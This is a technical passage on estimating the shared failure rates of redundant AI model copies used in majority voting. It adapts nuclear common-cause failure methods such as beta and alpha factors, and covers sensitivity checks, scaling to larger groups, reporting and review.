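Assuming independence would have put the vote's failure rate at 0.1 percent, 15 times too low. Giving no credit for redundancy would have put it at 1.8 percent, which is much closer to the true rate for these copies. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) warn against both extremes in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, because assuming independence can hide real risks and giving no credit leaves an operator unable to judge which safety investments are worth making.

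### Why the beta factor misses in both directions

The beta-factor model replaces double failures with fewer triple ones, as in the earlier example with nuclear alpha factors. The 12 double failures here produced 24 wrong answers, which the model counts as eight more triple failures. This raises the total from 18 triple failures to 26, or from 0.9 percent of inputs to 1.3 percent.

The vote looks more reliable than it is because those 26 triple failures replace the 30 double and triple failures that made it fail in the test.

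No single beta factor can correct both errors. A value of 0.50 reproduces the rate at which all three copies fail, but matching the vote's failure rate requires about 0.83. "The shared fraction" of a copy's failures can also mean three different things. It is 0.50 if it counts only failures shared by all three copies, 0.61 if it counts those shared with one particular other copy, and 0.72 if it counts those shared with at least one other copy. An analyst who reports a shared fraction has to say which definition it uses.

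### Using disagreement as a warning

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest, but do not test, sending a demand to a human reviewer when the models disagree. In the invented test, provided that correct answers match each other, the copies disagree on the 42 inputs with one or two failures, so a person would review 2.1 percent of the inputs. The failure rate would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 percent if the person resolved all 42 correctly, or to 1.1 percent if the person got a tenth of them wrong.

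This is a larger improvement than the vote alone makes. On the remaining 0.9 percent of inputs, all three copies are wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer, nothing alerts the reviewer.

A related calculation applies when one copy's answer is already known to be wrong. Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways to treat the other components after one has failed. The analyst can leave their failure probabilities unchanged, assume that they have all failed, or calculate the probability of a shared failure given the one already observed. For copies that received the same input, the last method gives a 50 percent chance that both of the others are wrong, 22 percent that exactly one is, and 28 percent that neither is. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives only a 1.1 percent chance that both are wrong, which would be right for a new, unrelated input.

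### From three copies to 100

Suppose the operator now wants to run 100 copies on each input. All 100 can fail only if the first three do, so the all-fail probability is at most 0.9 percent. Accounting for single and double failures lowers this cap slightly, to 0.82 percent. Sampling error matters more, since the true rate at which all three copies fail could be as high as about 1.3 percent. The beta-factor model gives 1.3 percent for any large group, which is above the cap calculated from the counts.

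The data provide no useful lower bound. The table shows four distributions of the per-input failure probability *p*. Three reproduce the counts of 30, 12 and 18 exactly. The fourth, a beta distribution, matches the mean and pairwise correlation and gives counts of about 26, 16 and 17, a difference well within sampling error.

| Assumed distribution of *p* | All 100 fail | More than half fail | At least one fails |
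|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 0.8% of inputs, 0.29 on 3.4%, otherwise 0 | 0.82% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Beta distribution | 0.08% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 on 1.0% of inputs, 0.24 on 3.6%, otherwise 0 | 0.006% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.82 on 1.6% of inputs, otherwise 0.005 | practically 0 | 1.6% | 38% |

The top and third rows differ mainly in whether a copy fails on the hardest inputs every time or 95 percent of the time. That small difference changes the probability that all copies fail by more than a factor of 100.

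How much the uncertainty matters depends on the success criterion. If harm requires more than half the copies to fail, the four distributions give answers within a factor of two of each other. If one failure is enough, the bottom row is by far the worst, although it is the safest if harm requires all 100 copies to fail at once.

Rerunning the 18 inputs on which all three copies failed would resolve much of this uncertainty. At 100 new runs per input, this would take 1,800 runs, compared with 6,000 in the original test. If the top row is correct, about 16 of the 18 inputs would fail in all 100 runs. If the third row is correct, probably none would. If the bottom row is correct, a typical input would fail in about 82 runs. The analyst could then estimate the all-fail probability from the inputs that failed in every run, though the estimate's precision would still depend on the original 2,000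 inputs.

### Sensitivity checks

For the vote among three copies, the sensitivity checks start with the parameters and end with the conditions of use.

| What the analyst changes | Range | Failure rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.5% |
| Q_t | 1.3% to 2.3% | 1.1% to 1.9% |
| Shared fraction (β, multiple Greek letter) | 0.62 to 0.82 | 1.3% to 1.7% |
| Form of dependence, if only pair data exist | any distribution that fits | 1.1% to 2.0% |
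| Share of inputs about tax | 5% to 40% | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| Failure rate of the voter | 0 to 1% | 1.5% to 2.5% |

The Q_t check keeps the alpha factors fixed, so the result rises in proportion to Q_t. The next check keeps Q_t and γ fixed and varies the shared fraction across its 95 percent interval. These checks cover the uncertainty in the estimates.

To check the form of dependence, the analyst considers what they would have concluded from testing the copies only in pairs. The pair results alone would have left open whether a vote was clearly better than one copy or slightly worse. The three-copy counts settle this for a group of three, but not for a larger group.

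The mix of inputs has the largest effect. In the earlier example, the 200 test inputs about tax produced 12 of the 18 triple failures. If they also produced four of the double failures, the vote fails on 8 percent of tax questions and 0.8 percent of the others. If 40 percent of real questions are about tax, the vote fails on 3.7 percent of inputs, which is well outside every interval calculated from the unweighted test results.

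An operator with a small usage log can bound the mix of requests in the same way as the alpha factors, as Tunctürk and colleagues propose. If 40 of 100 logged requests concern tax and the prior counts as ten observations, the share of tax requests lies between 36 and 45 percent, and the vote's failure rate lies between 3.4 and 4.1 percent. These ranges do not include sampling error.

The best evidence to collect next depends on whether uncertainty about the models or uncertainty about use affects the result more. Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-statement substances vary from 5 to 35 percent instead of fixing it at 20 percent. The range for their three-model system widened only from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so uncertainty about the models mattered more. In the tax example, uncertainty about use matters more, so a better usage log would help more than another thousand test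 inputs drawn from the old mix.

Once the voter fails on about 0.3 percent of inputs, the group does no better than one copy.

### When the shared fraction is near one

With a Q_t of 1.8 percent, raising the beta factor from 0.95 to 1 raises the vote's failure rate only from about 1.7 to 1.8 percent. With the beta factor at 1, moving Q_t across its interval raises the failure rate from 1.3 to 2.3 percent. In this case, the analyst should focus on Q_t, and especially on whether the test inputs match real use, because a different mix of inputs affects the failure rate mainly by changing Q_t.

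The form of dependence also matters less, at least for three copies, because nearly every input has a *p* close to 0 or 1. It can still matter for a large fleet, as the results for 100 copies show.

### Where counting is better than a formula

The standard formulas work well on the invented test because failures are rare. For the vote, their result is higher than the counted one by the equivalent of 0.15 of an input. The error can be large on harder tasks.

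Suppose three copies fail independently, each with a 30 percent chance of failing on any task. Out of 1,000 tasks, on average exactly one copy fails on 441, exactly two on 189 and all three on 27. An analyst who converts these counts to alpha factors and uses the usual formulas gets a failure rate of 28 percent for the majority vote, but the true rate is 21.6 percent. For all three copies failing, the analyst gets 5.8 percent instead of 2.7 percent. Both results are too high because the formulas count chance coincidences twice.

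The shared fraction is equally misleading on such tasks. The multiple Greek letter β comes out at 0.51 even though the copies fail independently, because when failures are frequent, half of one copy's errors can coincide with another's by chance. The analyst should therefore report the correlation between the copies, which is zero here, alongside the shared fraction.

Formulas for updating a probability after a failure can give impossible values even when failures are rare. Bäckström and colleagues approximate the chance that further components have failed when several are known to have failed. They divide the probability of the larger shared failure by the probability of a shared failure of exactly the components already lost. For the third of three copies, after two have failed, this gives 0.009/0.002 = 4.5, which cannot be a probability. The generic nuclear factors also give a value above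 1. The denominator leaves out triple failures, which account for most cases in which two copies fail. Counting the failures directly gives 0.82, because any given pair fails together on 22 inputs and the third copy also fails on 18 of them. Bäckström and colleagues do not offer this calculation in their software because they consider simultaneous failures of this kind extremely rare, but such failures are common among copies of a model.

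Counting also works when the copies are not interchangeable. If three copies have different system prompts, the analyst can record which of them failed on each input and calculate a rate for each of the seven possible combinations with at least one failure. Bäckström and colleagues recommend the basic parameter model for asymmetric groups because it allows a separate probability for each combination.

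Direct counting needs test results for the whole group under the conditions of use. A parametric model is still useful when the analyst has to extend the results to another group size or include the copies in a larger fault tree.

### What to report

The NRC asks its analysts to document any departure from its standard methods well enough for other specialists to review it. Its handbook has a volume of checklists for changes to plant risk models, with a summary of their main assumptions and unresolved technical issues. An analysis of copies needs more documentation than most plant studies because few of its methods are standard.

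The most useful thing to publish is the number of inputs on which zero, one, two and three copies failed. Readers can calculate Q_t, every shared fraction and the vote's failure rate from these four numbers, but they can't recover the numbers from a beta factor. For the invented test, a short statement of the result could be:

> Three copies of one model version, with the same system prompt and randomness setting, answered 2,000 distinct inputs, of which 10 percent concerned tax. No copy failed on 1,940 inputs, exactly one failed on 30, two failed on 12, and all three failed on 18. On average, a single copy fails on 1.8 percent of inputs (95 percent interval 1.3 to 2.3), and a two-of-three vote fails on 1.5 percent (1.0 to 2.0). If 40 percent of inputs concern tax, the vote fails on 3.7 percent. These rates assume that the voting step makes no errors and that nobody has chosen inputs to cause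 failure. They do not apply to more than three copies or to a changed model or prompt.

The full account should also define a failure, a demand and the group, explain how the analyst graded the answers, and list any inputs removed from the test. If different models are available, it should compare the vote with the best of those models as well as with one copy. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend reporting a range for a stated mix of inputs and explaining what limits the range's width. They also suggest repeating the assessment before release whenever the model, prompt or usage changes.

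A failure rate that looks small per input can still make at least one failure likely over many inputs. If each input is drawn independently from the tested mix, the chance that the vote has made no mistake falls below one half after 46 inputs, compared with 39 for a single copy.

### What to check in a review

A reviewer can detect several common mistakes without rerunning the model.

| Mistake | Sign of it | Effect in the invented test |
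|---|---|---|
| Beta factor borrowed from hardware | A value near 0.1 and no count of joint failures | Vote fails on 0.26% of inputs instead of 1.5% |
| Runs counted as inputs | Sample size equals inputs multiplied by runs | Interval for Q_t is a third too narrow |
| Pairwise correlation used for a whole fleet | The same all-fail probability for every group size | 1.1% for 100 copies, above the cap from the counts |
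| Staggered formula used for simultaneous tests | Calculated triple-failure rate differs from the counted one | 0.54% instead of 0.9% |
| Beta factor given without Q_t | No failure rate for a single copy | Nobody can calculate the system's failure rate |

Readers can easily overlook a missing Q_t because a low beta factor seems reassuring. Suppose one model has a beta factor of 0.5 and fails on 2 percent of inputs, while another has a beta factor of 0.9 and fails on 0.5 percent. Under the beta-factor model, three copies of the first all fail together on 1 percent of inputs and three copies of the second on 0.45 percent, so the group with the higher beta factor fails completely less than half as often.

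A reviewer should look for errors that overstate shared failure and errors that understate it. The NRC cautions that uncertainty in common-cause modelling can overstate the potential for shared failure and affect decisions based on the results. A faulty answer key also overstates it, so the reviewer should confirm that the analyst has checked the cases where all three copies were marked wrong. The reviewer should also ask for the raw answers to some inputs where all three were marked right, since a lenient grader can hide a misconception that every copy shares.
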